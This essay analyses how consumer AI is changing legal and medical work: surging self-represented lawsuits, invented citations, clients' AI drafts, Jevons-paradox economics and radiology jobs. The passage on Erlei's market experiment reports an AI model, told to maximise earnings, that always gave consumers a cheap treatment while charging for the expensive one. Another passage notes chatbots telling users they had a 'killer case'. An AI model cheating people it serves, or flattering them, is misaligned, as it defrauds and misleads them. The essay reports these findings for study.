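The surge may have causes other than AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy blame AI without ruling out other causes, such as household debt and reduced enforcement by federal agencies. It also questions the software they used to detect AI text and objects to their treating poor litigants as a burden.

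Its basic point about causation is correct. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there are no courts without it to compare. Shah and Levy concede that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect", and Cohen-Sasson calls his design descriptive. But they have also made stronger claims. Shah and Levy call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, and Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that "it has to be something to do with the emergence of AI". Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts replied in the same article that no one had yet shown that AI was causing lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed.

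Debt has grown over the same years and is a plausible rival explanation, but it doesn't fit well with the fall in the number of self-represented defendants. Georgetown Law notes that credit card balances have reached $1.28 trillion, and that people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. Those people would be defendants. Debt could also produce plaintiffs, such as borrowers who sue a collector or try to stop a foreclosure, but it would be strange if it added plaintiffs without also adding defendants.

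Courts let people who can't afford the $405 filing fee sue without paying it in advance. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with this waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, but the number with waivers still rose by about 30% because there were many more plaintiffs. Poorer people therefore contributed to the surge, but less than people who could pay the fee.

The recession of 2007 to 2009 is the best test of how much hardship alone can increase self-representation. Shah and Levy cite research by Gough and Taylor Poppe, who found that the self-represented share stayed near 11% from 1999 to 2018, including the years after the 2008 crash. Georgetown Law interprets Shah and Levy's data differently and reports that the share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. Tashea, using court statistics, reports that the number of self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% from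 2007 to 2013.

This disagreement probably arises partly because Shah and Levy use two sets of court data. The usual share is about 11% in one and about 14% in the other, perhaps because the second includes petitions from people in immigration detention. The recent increase is larger and faster than the one in the recession, whichever figure for the recession is right. The share rose by 5.4 percentage points in the two years to fiscal 2025, and the number of cases is 79% above its old average.

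Financial distress is also much less common than it was then, at least measured by bankruptcies. Law Week Colorado's *Bankruptcies rise 12.2 percent in fiscal year 2026* reports 608,511 bankruptcies in the year to June 2026, down from a peak of nearly 1.6 million in 2010. Bankruptcies have risen by 60% since mid-2022, so the timing of the increase fits Georgetown Law's argument, although the number of bankruptcies is still too low to fit it.

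Georgetown Law is right that self-representation was rising before ChatGPT. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the self-represented share was 13.06% in the last year before ChatGPT's release, well above the long-run average of 11.33%. The increase by fiscal 2025 is 6.5 percentage points when measured from that year, compared with 8.3 when measured from the long-run average. But the earlier rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In the higher of Shah and Levy's two series, the share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022, and reached 19.9% in 2025.

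Reduced federal enforcement could explain some of the most recent growth. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People who might have relied on these agencies may have sued on their own instead, and civil rights is one of the areas where self-representation grew most. However, self-represented cases were already about 8,300 above their old average when fiscal 2024 ended in September 2024, before the new administration took office in January 2025. That was 45% of the increase reached a year later.

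Docket entries per case rose clearly only in 2025, when better chatbots, economic strain and the change in enforcement coincided. A plaintiff who would once have had an agency on her side might also file more motions. The increase in the number of cases is therefore stronger evidence about AI than the 38% increase in entries per case.

### What the AI detector found

Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, through a commercial AI detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026.

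Georgetown Law objects that the published test of Pangram did not use legal documents, and that such tools often wrongly flag the work of people who write English as a second language. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which largely resolves the first objection. This is weaker evidence against the second, because lawyers wrote most of the complaints in the archive and few may have come from self-represented immigrants. Georgetown Law also notes that detectors miss paraphrased AI text, but such misses would make the true rate higher than 18%.

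Shah and Levy drew their 1,600 complaints from all federal civil complaints, most of them probably by lawyers. Georgetown Law wrongly describes the sample as filings by self-represented litigants. It also treats the sample as central to the paper, although the paper's counts of cases don't depend on the detector. The critique misses another weakness, which is that the 18% shows AI text is common in federal complaints but not that the new self-represented plaintiffs wrote it. Cohen-Sasson's results fill some of this gap because he looked only at self-represented plaintiffs and used a different method.

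### Losses, settlements and blame

Finally, Georgetown Law objects that using the word "burden" blames people for turning to the only help they can afford. It points out that, in Shah and Levy's own figures for cases that ended within 180 days, self-represented litigants now lose less often and settle more often.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
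| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Judgment against the self-represented side | 19% | 13% |
| Judgment for the self-represented side | under 1% | under 1% |

Losses did fall by six percentage points, but Georgetown Law leaves out the three-point rise in dismissals, which are usually also defeats. Together, dismissals and losses fell from 79% to 76%, which would be a modest improvement if the people in the two periods were comparable.

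Self-represented people probably had not become better at litigation. Before ChatGPT, the defendant was the only self-represented party in about 19% of self-represented cases, and by fiscal 2025 that share had fallen to 9%. Courts usually dismiss a plaintiff's bad case, but they enter judgment against a defendant who has a bad case. Fewer self-represented defendants would therefore mean fewer losses and more dismissals, even if nobody had become better at litigation. The rise in settlements is harder to explain this way. Plaintiffs may be doing better, or some defendants may be paying to avoid answering a stream of motions.

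Better outcomes wouldn't remove the burden, because a strong claim also takes a judge's time, often more than a weak one. The extra time may be worthwhile if it gives a remedy to someone who could not have sued before.

Georgetown Law has better support for its claim that represented parties deserve more attention. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 in the first 180 days. The increase per case was smaller than in self-represented cases, but there are about five times as many cases with lawyers. If these rates held nationwide for a year, cases with lawyers would produce about 890,000 more entries than before ChatGPT, and self-represented cases about 570,000 more. Lawyers may therefore be adding more to judges' paperwork than people without lawyers are. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too.

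### Checking citations that may not exist

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and people copy them into their filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court rulings that deal with such filings. In one entry, for a bankruptcy appeal in April 2026, a self-represented litigant cited three decisions that did not exist and misrepresented a fourth.

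The database had 712 cases worldwide at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By 4 June 2026 it had 1,545, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 US cases at about the same date, roughly 60% involving self-represented litigants and 40% involving lawyers.

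That makes about 630 US cases involving self-represented litigants in three years, a small number compared with the roughly 41,000 such litigants who went to federal court in fiscal 2025 alone. But the database includes only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a judge wrote about it. A judge who finds that a citation is false may ignore it and rule on the rest.

Courts and opposing lawyers also have to check for invented citations in the many filings that contain none. Nobody can tell from the page which citations are real, so a careful reader has to look up all of them. At Cohen-Sasson's median rates, a 5,000-word complaint would contain 30 citations if it was AI-flagged and 22 if it wasn't. At two minutes per citation, checking them would take an hour for the first complaint and 44 minutes for the second, even if every citation were genuine. Software can now do part of this,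 and Charlotin offers an automated checker. Judging whether a real decision supports the point it is cited for is harder to automate.

Law360 Canada reports a similar pattern in Canadian courts. A search of decisions from 2024 to March 2026 found 111 that mentioned fictitious cases, which came from self-represented litigants in 87 of the decisions (78.4%). Judges identified 211 invented citations in 57 of the decisions, or nearly four per decision. In the other 54, they didn't say which citations were false.

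### How courts have responded

By early 2026, judges in the US had imposed financial penalties on at least 24 of the self-represented litigants responsible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. That is a small fraction of those caught. A fine may not deter someone who has no money or doesn't know that chatbots invent cases, and the judge has to write another order to impose it.

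Other judges have refused to search through everything a litigant sends. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed one suit, saying that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. This leaves litigants to select the relevant material themselves. It may also cause a good claim to fail if a chatbot has buried it in bad prose, as Tyminski thought had happened in Ohio.

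New York legislators have considered a bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of those that do. Cohen-Sasson opposes banning litigants from using AI, because courts would struggle to enforce a ban and some people get remedies with its help. He prefers staff training and procedures for sorting cases on arrival. Shah and Levy suggest sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the district judges, or letting judges use AI themselves.

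They make these suggestions because the courts can't easily hire. Only Congress can create new judgeships, and the federal district courts have had 677 every year from 2021 to 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. The 18,280 additional self-represented cases come to 27 more per judgeship each year.

The number of working judges has grown, however, because presidents and the Senate have filled empty seats. Judgeships were vacant for a total of 898 months in the year to June 2022 and 262 months in the year to June 2026. The difference is equivalent to 53 extra judges, about 9% more than in 2022. This may be one reason self-represented cases haven't slowed down. Filling vacancies can add few more judges, since only 28 district judgeships were vacant in mid-June 2026, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Government Relations Update* (2026).

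Petitions from people in immigration detention now add much more to judges' work than chatbots do. They are the main reason filings of all kinds per judgeship rose from 571 to 678 in the year to June 2026. Washington Examiner's *Wrongful detention suits fuel unprecedented uptick in federal cases* reports 105 of these petitions in March 2025 and more than 9,000 in March 2026. The March 2026 figure is about 13 per judgeship. The official count of 41,788 self-represented cases doesn't include them, because the courts class them as prisoner petitions. But the same judges decide them, so judges' heavy workload in 2026 is poor evidence of AI's effect.

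State courts hear more than 90% of US civil cases, and Shah and Levy expect the effect there to be larger because filing is cheaper and the rules are simpler. They have begun to collect state data but have not published results. AI advice could also add work without adding cases. In debt collection, the largest companies often win because the person they sue never responds, and a court can dispose of such a case in minutes. If a chatbot helps that person write an answer, a judge has to hear both sides.

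## Clients who bring AI drafts to lawyers

People can draft court papers with a chatbot and pay a lawyer only to review them, instead of going to court alone or paying a lawyer for everything. The Reddit user with the immigration suit did this, drafting with Copilot and paying $150 for the polishing. If many people do the same, lawyers get small jobs from clients who could not have afforded full service. If few pay for a review, lawyers lose the drafting work and nobody qualified checks the drafts.

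### Who checks before acting

The closest look at clients who bring AI drafts to lawyers comes from pseudonymous posts on Reddit. For *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) searched three forums about law and three about AI tools for posts from January 2023 to January 2026. Keywords such as "lawyer" and "court" produced 10,289 candidates. A language model picked out those in which people described using AI on a legal matter, and two of the researchers then kept only first-person accounts of real cases, which left 153. In 118 of them (77%), the person had used AI to draft something, such as a demand letter or a court filing.

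The researchers labelled each account by area of law, opponent, outcome and what the AI did. They also recorded whether the person had checked the advice by comparing it with another model's answer, looking it up in an authoritative source or asking a professional. Only 17.3% reported any of these checks. Separately, in 30 accounts (19.6%), the person posted the AI's advice on Reddit for comment before deciding what to do. At least 63% therefore reported neither checking the advice nor posting it for comment.

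The 17.3% is about 27 accounts, and Owens and colleagues don't say how many of those involved a lawyer. In 15 of them, people compared several chatbots, which one person described as making the models "argue with each other". A professional checked the advice in at most 27 cases, and probably far fewer, because some of the other 12 people will have looked up the law themselves.

Asking Reddit was free, but the number and relevance of replies varied by forum. Posts in the AI forums drew 38.4 replies on average, but only 11% of those replies discussed the substance of the problem. Posts in the legal forums drew an average of 2.5 replies, and 66% of those discussed the substance.

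A sample like this can't show what share of chatbot users pay a lawyer. Some people will have checked the advice without mentioning it, so Owens and colleagues treat their figure for unchecked advice as an upper limit. Others may have hired a lawyer after posting. The sample also leans towards people without lawyers, since someone who beat a landlord alone has more reason to post than someone whose lawyer has just corrected their draft. Owens and colleagues report about 20 favourable outcomes for every adverse one, though their breakdown by type of opponent implies nearer 10 to 1. Either ratio suggests that the sample over-represents successful disputes.

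The posts can show why people don't have a lawyer check their letters. Several users said that a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving one. If the letter works because it looks like a lawyer's, paying a lawyer to correct it seems pointless. The letter may instead create work for the landlord's lawyer, if the landlord doesn't give in and seeks legal advice.

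*People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a survey that avoids some of these problems by starting from people with disputes. The British legal charity JUSTICE questioned 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. A sixth had used a chatbot, and 6% had used nothing else. If the 6% is a share of everyone surveyed, about a third of the chatbot users relied on it alone. The rest had other help, though not necessarily from a lawyer.

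Some people already had a lawyer and used the chatbot to check on their lawyer. One woman thought it "very unprofessional" that her solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. Others asked whether a solicitor's conduct might justify a complaint. Lawyers may then have to spend time defending work that was adequate.

American figures come mainly from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. Its *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) surveyed 1,000 US adults. Among those who had asked AI a legal question, just over half thought the answer was sufficient. The answers directed 28% to contact a lawyer and convinced 12% that their problem wasn't worth pursuing. Clio takes this as a sign that AI may bring lawyers more clients than it takes away, but people who are told to see a lawyer may not do so, as the medical evidence showed. The groups are also small. *Sending your lawyer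 AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) reports that nearly one in four adults in Clio's 2026 survey had asked AI a legal question. If the share was similar a year earlier, the 28% is about 70 people and the 12% about 30.

*Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the price-comparison website Uswitch, in which 39% said they would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor. As reasons for preferring AI to a professional, 41% mentioned that it was free or cheaper and 29% that its advice would be easy to verify. Most of that 29% are probably wrong, because legal advice is a credence good, meaning that buyers struggle to judge its quality even after they receive it. People who think they can easily verify the advice themselves are unlikely to pay for a check.

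### Fewer complaints, but longer ones

The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned the only survey here that covered whether AI discourages complaints as well as encourages them. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,196 adults, of whom 22% had made or considered a formal complaint in the past year about a regulated service, which could be something other than a law firm. Of those, 54% had used AI to help. Among people who used AI to decide whether to complain, 47% said it had swayed them against complaining and 32% said it had swayed them towards it (Rose, 2026, *LeO*).

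At face value, that is a large fall in s, the share of people who take a problem further. Of every 100 people who asked AI whether to complain, 47 dropped a complaint, 32 made one they would not otherwise have made, and 21 did what they would have done anyway. If none of the 21 complained, AI cut the number of complaints from 47 to 32. If all of them did, it cut the number from 68 to 53. Each complaint would then have to take 28% to 47% longer to cancel out the fall.

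The ombudsman's staff reviewed 200 complaint files, half of them about home purchases, and found signs of AI use in 51%. Some of the AI-assisted complaints were clear and easy to resolve. Others were long and legalistic, with references nobody could substantiate and no practical request. The ombudsman saw "a possible relationship" between heavier use of AI and complaints that were harder to resolve, but didn't measure how long they took. Some of the 47 might never have complained anyway, so their survey answers have the same weakness as those of patients who said a chatbot had kept them at home. Still, the answers are a reason to doubt that more AI-written complaints mean more complaints overall.

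### What lawyers see

Some clients arrive convinced that they will win. Dave Jochnowitz, a partner at Outten & Golden, said that ChatGPT was telling people they had a "killer case", according to ABA Journal's *Are more clients turning to artificial intelligence for legal advice?* Clients of a firm in Ohio have relied on AI advice to tell their lawyers what outcome to expect, even when the lawyers advised otherwise. An employment lawyer in Ontario has had to talk clients out of legally invalid claims against managers and colleagues. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, reports that both firms now cover AI use in the agreement a client signs at the start.

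Checking a client's research can take longer than answering the question behind it. Davies, who defends people against criminal charges in Kansas, sometimes gets 20 pages of AI research from a client with a single question, such as whether the court can dismiss a charge. If the pages cite a promising decision from Tennessee, he has to read it, check whether the rule also applies in Kansas and compare the facts with his client's. The client pays for the extra time, and Davies may still not know what happened between the client and the police, which he needed to hear first.

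Dutch lawyers report the same thing. Het Financieele Dagblad, a business newspaper, contacted dozens of law firms, and DutchNews.nl's *Lawyers waste hours checking AI documents produced by clients* (2026) summarises its findings. Some clients put together complete case files with AI and expect the lawyer to submit them unchanged. Laura Smit, an employment lawyer, said she had become a "bullshit checker" on top of her ordinary work. The newspaper also cited a Deloitte survey in which 60% of law firms saw clients attempting simple legal tasks with AI in the hope of a quicker result or a lower fee, according to NL Times' *Lawyers increasingly have to convince clients that AI chatbots give bad advice*. The 60% is weak evidence of how much work this creates, because a firm with two such clients a year could give the same answer as one that sees them every day.

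A lawyer can also decline to check the AI's output. *When Clients Bring Their Own AI* (Ritchie, 2026) describes two occasions in one week when a client had pasted Ritchie's confidential advice into the free version of ChatGPT and returned with a long list of issues. Ritchie thought that explaining everything wrong with the list would probably waste his time. Declining to check keeps t, the expert time per case, from rising, but the client may go on believing the chatbot.

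Clio's interviews suggest a market for cheap reviews may be forming. A lawyer in Washington who runs her own practice said that one potential client's AI drafts were "pretty on point", and that clients would rather have ChatGPT write a document and a lawyer review it than pay a lawyer to draft it. But a corporate lawyer in California finds such documents about 80% right and never free of errors. He has to read them with extra care because the sentences are well written even when they serve no purpose.

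Lawyers' workload depends a good deal on which of them is right. Suppose an agreement takes three hours to draft from scratch and one hour to review. Each client who switches to a review takes away two hours of the lawyer's work, and the lawyer needs two new review clients to replace them. If the AI draft is muddled and takes two and a half hours to repair, the lawyer loses only half an hour of work and the client saves very little. A client can't easily tell in advance whether her draft will need that much repair.

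These are lawyers' impressions, and nobody timed the work. Lawyers, like doctors, may also find their clients more demanding simply because clients now settle the easy questions with chatbots.

### What the legal market shows

If consumer AI were greatly changing the amount of paid legal work, lawyers' jobs, fees or hours should show some sign of it. The US had 864,800 lawyers in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that number will grow 4% by 2034. Of the students who graduated from US law schools in 2024, 93.4% had jobs within ten months, the highest share on record. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, cites these figures and argues that they would already have fallen if AI threatened lawyers' employment.

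The graduate hiring figures rule out a sudden collapse. But these graduates had found their jobs by early 2025, and large American firms choose many of their recruits a year or more before they start work. A slow loss of work on wills, leases and small disputes would also affect lawyers who work alone before it showed up in graduate hiring.

Reviews are easy to price in advance, so a wave of AI drafts should make flat fees more common, but the evidence on fees is mixed. Clio found that 59% of US firms charged flat fees for at least some work in 2024, after a rise that began in 2020. More recent data reported in Ambrogi (2026), *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, show that flat fees became less common over the past year among small and midsized firms. Among those firms, the ones that bill only by the hour outnumber the ones that charge only flat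 fees by nearly five to one. In Britain and Ireland, fixed fees already cover 53% of matters and hourly billing 32%, according to a Clio survey of more than 500 legal professionals and 500 members of the public. A firm on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for the time it spends on a client's AI research unless it has included that time in the price.

AI has not made lawyers noticeably cheaper either. In Clio's 2025 survey, 26% of the US firms that used AI most widely had raised their prices because of it, and 11% had lowered them.

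The figures on hours mostly reflect lawyers' and companies' own use of AI. *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) cites a report from Clio that AI is raising billable hours, and one from the legal software company Everlaw that companies' legal departments use AI to spend less on outside firms. *AI set to reshape legal work, law firm pricing and legal careers* describes a spring 2026 Deloitte survey of 121 senior legal leaders, which found that companies expected to automate more legal work or bring it in-house. These findings don't cover individual clients, such as a tenant who consults a chatbot. The small firms where such a tenant might go have also adopted AI. Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* reports that 71% of lawyers practising alone and 75% of small firms use it. Because lawyers and their clients adopted AI over the same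 few years, a change in total hours can't show which group caused it.

Visits to law firms' websites are slightly more direct evidence of how the public behaves. Legal Futures' *Practice-area searches to law firms fell 36% this summer* (2026) reports a marketing agency's data on Google clicks in the summer of 2026. Clicks from people searching for an area of law fell by 36%, while clicks from people searching for a firm by name held steady. We would expect this pattern if people with a general question now get their answer from AI and people who have already chosen a lawyer behave as before. But LawFuel's *The Law Firm AI Traffic Apocalypse That Hasn't Arrived* (2026) describes an audit of law firm websites that found traffic steady. And many of the people who used to click on a page about tenancy deposits were never going to hire a lawyer, so a firm that loses these readers does not necessarily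 lose clients.

So far, no change in lawyers' jobs, fees or hours can be attributed to consumer AI, though it could still be having a modest effect in either direction.

### Whether cheaper law means more legal work

Chang, a research fellow at New York University, expects AI to expand legal work. He builds on the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making coal power worth paying for in more industries. Chang expects the same of legal work for four reasons. Lower costs bring in clients who could not afford a lawyer before, and they also release latent demand. Standards rise, as they did when computerised research led lawyers to research more thoroughly instead of billing fewer hours. AI also creates new tasks, such as checking its output.

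He is mostly writing about AI that lawyers use. His mechanisms work differently when the public uses it.

| Mechanism | When lawyers use AI | When the public uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Fees can fall, which attracts clients | Doing without a lawyer gets cheaper, so some clients leave |
| Latent demand | More people can afford to have a lawyer handle a problem | More people learn they have a claim, and some pursue it alone |
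| Higher standards | Lawyers research each case more thoroughly | Clients bring more arguments that need an answer |
| New tasks | Lawyers check their own AI drafts | Lawyers check their clients' AI drafts |

The first row is the main difficulty for Chang's argument. Jevons's engines made coal more useful, but a chatbot competes with the lawyer, so it is more like oil, which later competed with coal. The last two rows support Chang's argument even for consumer AI, although part of what he counts as an expansion of legal work is the oversight burden itself.

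Chang's evidence from other industries is also weaker than it looks. He cites a review that found a typical rebound of 20% to 40% in energy use, meaning that new consumption cancels only that share of the saving. With a 40% rebound, a tool that halved the hours spent on each case would still reduce total hours by 30%. Total use rises, as Jevons described, only when the rebound exceeds 100%, which may be rare according to another of Chang's sources.

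Chang's best comparison for consumer AI is the cash machine, because customers operate it without a professional. Tellers per urban branch in the US fell from about 20 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them. Together, these changes imply about 7% fewer tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). But Chang also cites a rise of about 123,000 teller jobs between 1999 and 2009, so other factors must have added to the total.

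His central figure comes from a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid. The study found that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. This figure measures need, which is much greater than demand because many of these people could not pay a lawyer. Owens and colleagues cite research from several countries showing that many people never recognise such problems as legal, and that even among those who do, only a minority seek professional advice.

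Chang blurs the same distinction when he writes, citing a podcast, that 77% of potential demand for legal services is hidden. Clio's report gives 77% as the share of legal problems that people handle without a legal professional, citing a survey in 45 countries. If the two figures have the same origin, a share of legal problems has been presented as a share of potential demand.

Chang acknowledges that a poor family might still be unable to pay if fees fell from $250 an hour to $25. He answers that the new demand would come through legal aid organisations with fixed budgets. If AI cut the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80%, a clinic could represent five tenants for what it now spends on one.

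That would be very good for the other four tenants, but it wouldn't add any work for lawyers. A fixed budget pays for a fixed number of lawyers' hours. The clinic handles five times as many cases in a fifth of the time each, so the total hours stay the same. Chang concludes that total demand for legal labour would grow, but that would require a larger budget.

Lawyers' total workload could even shrink. Organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation receive nearly two million requests a year and turn away 49% of them for lack of resources. If each case took 80% less time, they could handle every current request in about 39% of the time their staff now spend, assuming the cases they turn away are like the ones they accept. Requests would have to rise to about two and a half times the current number to keep their lawyers fully occupied. Consumer AI could contribute to such a rise, since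 a tenant who learns from a chatbot that she has a defence may look for a lawyer to argue it. One of the Reddit users was facing eviction, and ChatGPT reminded them in every session to contact a law firm that would take the case for free.

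## The supply, pay and training of people able to check

AI can save legal or medical work in two ways, which affect experts' workload and pay differently. A lawyer who drafts faster with AI can serve more clients at a lower price, and Chang's essay is mostly about this effect. A client with a chatbot may not need the lawyer, or may bring her a draft to check.

### When AI makes experts faster

Suppose AI halves the hours an expert needs for each case, and competition halves the price. Whether the profession then has more work or less depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is constant, halving the price multiplies the number of cases by 2^e. Each case takes half as long, so:

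**new total hours = old total hours × 2^e ÷ 2**

| Elasticity (e) | Total hours if the price halves | Total hours if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.58 |
| 1 | × 1 | × 0.67 |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.77 |

The middle column shows the Jevons argument in numbers. There, experts pass the whole saving on to their clients, and total hours still grow only if e is above 1. If experts pass on half the saving, so that the price falls by a quarter, hours shrink in all three rows, and e would have to exceed 2.4 for them to grow. Lawyers don't seem to be passing much on so far. Among the US firms that used AI most widely in 2025, more had raised their prices because of it than had lowered them.

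If an expert can handle two cases in the time one used to take and the price per case halves, she earns the same per hour as before. If the price falls by only a quarter, she earns 50% more per hour. But even with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, the profession's total hours of work then fall by 23%, so the experts who stay busy do well while others lose work.

### When the public has an alternative

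A chatbot that the public uses doesn't change the expert's speed or price, so the formula doesn't apply. It changes how many people want the expert at that price. Making AI advice nearly free lowers demand for experts if the advice is a substitute for them and raises it if the advice is a complement.

Until more lawyers qualify, a rise in demand for their work raises fees and waiting times more than hours worked. Suppose the lawyers in a town have 1,000 hours to sell each month and sell them all. If chatbot advice creates another 200 hours of work, they still work 1,000 hours but can charge more, and some of the new clients will wait or go without. If chatbots instead replace 200 hours of the lawyers' work, the lawyers have to cut their fees or sit idle for some of that time.

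Both changes are happening at the same time. If lawyers' own use of AI increases their hours by 41%, as in the table's most favourable case, chatbots would have to take 29% of the cases to cancel the increase. At an elasticity of 0.5, lawyers lose 29% of their hours even if no clients leave for chatbots. A free alternative probably also makes demand more elastic, because clients who find the fee too high can use it instead. Lawyers who pass on their savings should then keep more of their clients than those who don't.

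### Choosing between a human and an AI expert

An experiment on credence goods offers some evidence about why people might choose one or the other. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Alexander Erlei recruited Americans online to play a market game with four experts and four consumers. Each consumer had either a big problem or a small one, both equally likely, and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the consumer. The expert knew which it was and could use an expensive treatment, which cost the expert 6 points and solved both kinds, or a cheap one, which cost 2 points and solved only the small kind. Consumers saw the experts' prices and either picked an expert or stayed out of the market and kept 1.6 points.

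With no rules against cheating, 66% of consumers went to an expert when the experts were human, but only 44% to 50% did when the expert was the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on what data Erlei had given it. They were right to be cautious, because the AI, which Erlei had told to maximise its own earnings, always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. About 30% of the human experts tried to cheat at least one consumer. In one version the AI charged 5 points, and because the cheap treatment works half the time, the average consumer who bought it gained nothing and would have done better to stay away.

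The difference disappeared when Erlei added a liability rule that forced experts to solve the problem. About 78% of consumers then went to an expert, whether the expert was human or AI.

In the last experiment, 610 consumers chose among human experts who could let the AI make their decisions. A large majority of the experts did, and consumers could see which ones. With no rules and an AI that always pursued profit, 20% of consumers chose an expert who made the decisions personally. When Erlei disclosed the AI's goal, the share was 53%. The profit-seeking AI charged less than most humans, which probably explains its popularity while its goal was hidden.

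In another version, experts could choose the AI's goal. Disclosing these goals cut the share of consumers who picked a profit-seeking AI from 53% to 11%, and raised the share who picked one that maximised the two sides' combined earnings from 20% to 58%. Consumers evidently cared more about price and motive than about whether a human made the decision. If patients and legal clients are similar, human experts can't count on clients wanting a human for its own sake, but they may keep those who want someone to be responsible for the result.

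The game differs a lot from consulting a free chatbot, though. The AI charged for its services and passed the money to a human, whereas ChatGPT doesn't earn more by undertreating someone. Erlei also gave every expert a correct diagnosis, so consumers had to worry about dishonesty but not about mistakes, which are the main reason to have a professional check a chatbot's advice.

### Why radiologists are still busy

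Radiology is the best-known field in which AI was expected to replace experts. The software goes to hospitals rather than patients, so radiology is evidence about AI that makes experts faster, not about consumer AI.

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has since grown by about 10%. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton later said he was talking only about image analysis.

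Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives $520,000, probably from the previous year's survey, and puts the increase since 2015 at 48%. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the increase after inflation was closer to 10%.

Mousa's first explanation is that the software is too limited. Most models look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points in a hospital where nobody has tested them. This explanation was reasonable for the products on sale in 2025, but it will matter less as general-purpose models improve.

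*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes the MASAI breast-screening trial, in which one radiologist with AI did as well as the usual two readers and the reading workload fell by 44%. In a British breast-screening trial, AI replaced the second reader and human reading fell by 46%. Much of this reduction comes from dropping the second reader. American clinics don't normally use one, so they have less to gain. The Jevons effect, in which faster reading would lead to more scans, is unlikely in screening because the programme decides how many women to invite. Faster reading therefore reduces radiologists' reading hours.

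Payment and insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." The article disputes this, but if Katz is even partly right, changing the rules could quickly remove much of radiologists' work.

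Payment also affects which tools spread. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) gives the example of early software for reading mammograms. It became common after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found that it didn't make diagnoses more accurate. According to Mousa, clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer, so the software added to doctors' work.

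Radiologists observed at three hospitals in 2012 spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. AI that halved reading time would save these radiologists 18% of their hours. Someone who reads scans from home all day would save much more.

Mousa also argues that faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, as it did when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the switch. In the US, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

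If both sets of figures applied everywhere, total reading hours would have risen by 26% for X-rays (1.6 ÷ 1.27) and fallen by 19% for CT (1.6 ÷ 1.98). CT use probably grew faster than the average, so CT reading hours may not have fallen. Even so, the example doesn't clearly show that faster reading added to radiologists' work.

Insured patients don't pay the full price of a scan, so scans became easier to get mainly because the wait fell. For patients sent home from the emergency department, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. If this halving caused all of the 60% increase in scans, the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting time was about 0.68 (2^0.68 = 1.6), which is too low for the Jevons effect. An ageing population and better scanners must have caused some of the increase, so the true elasticity was probably lower.

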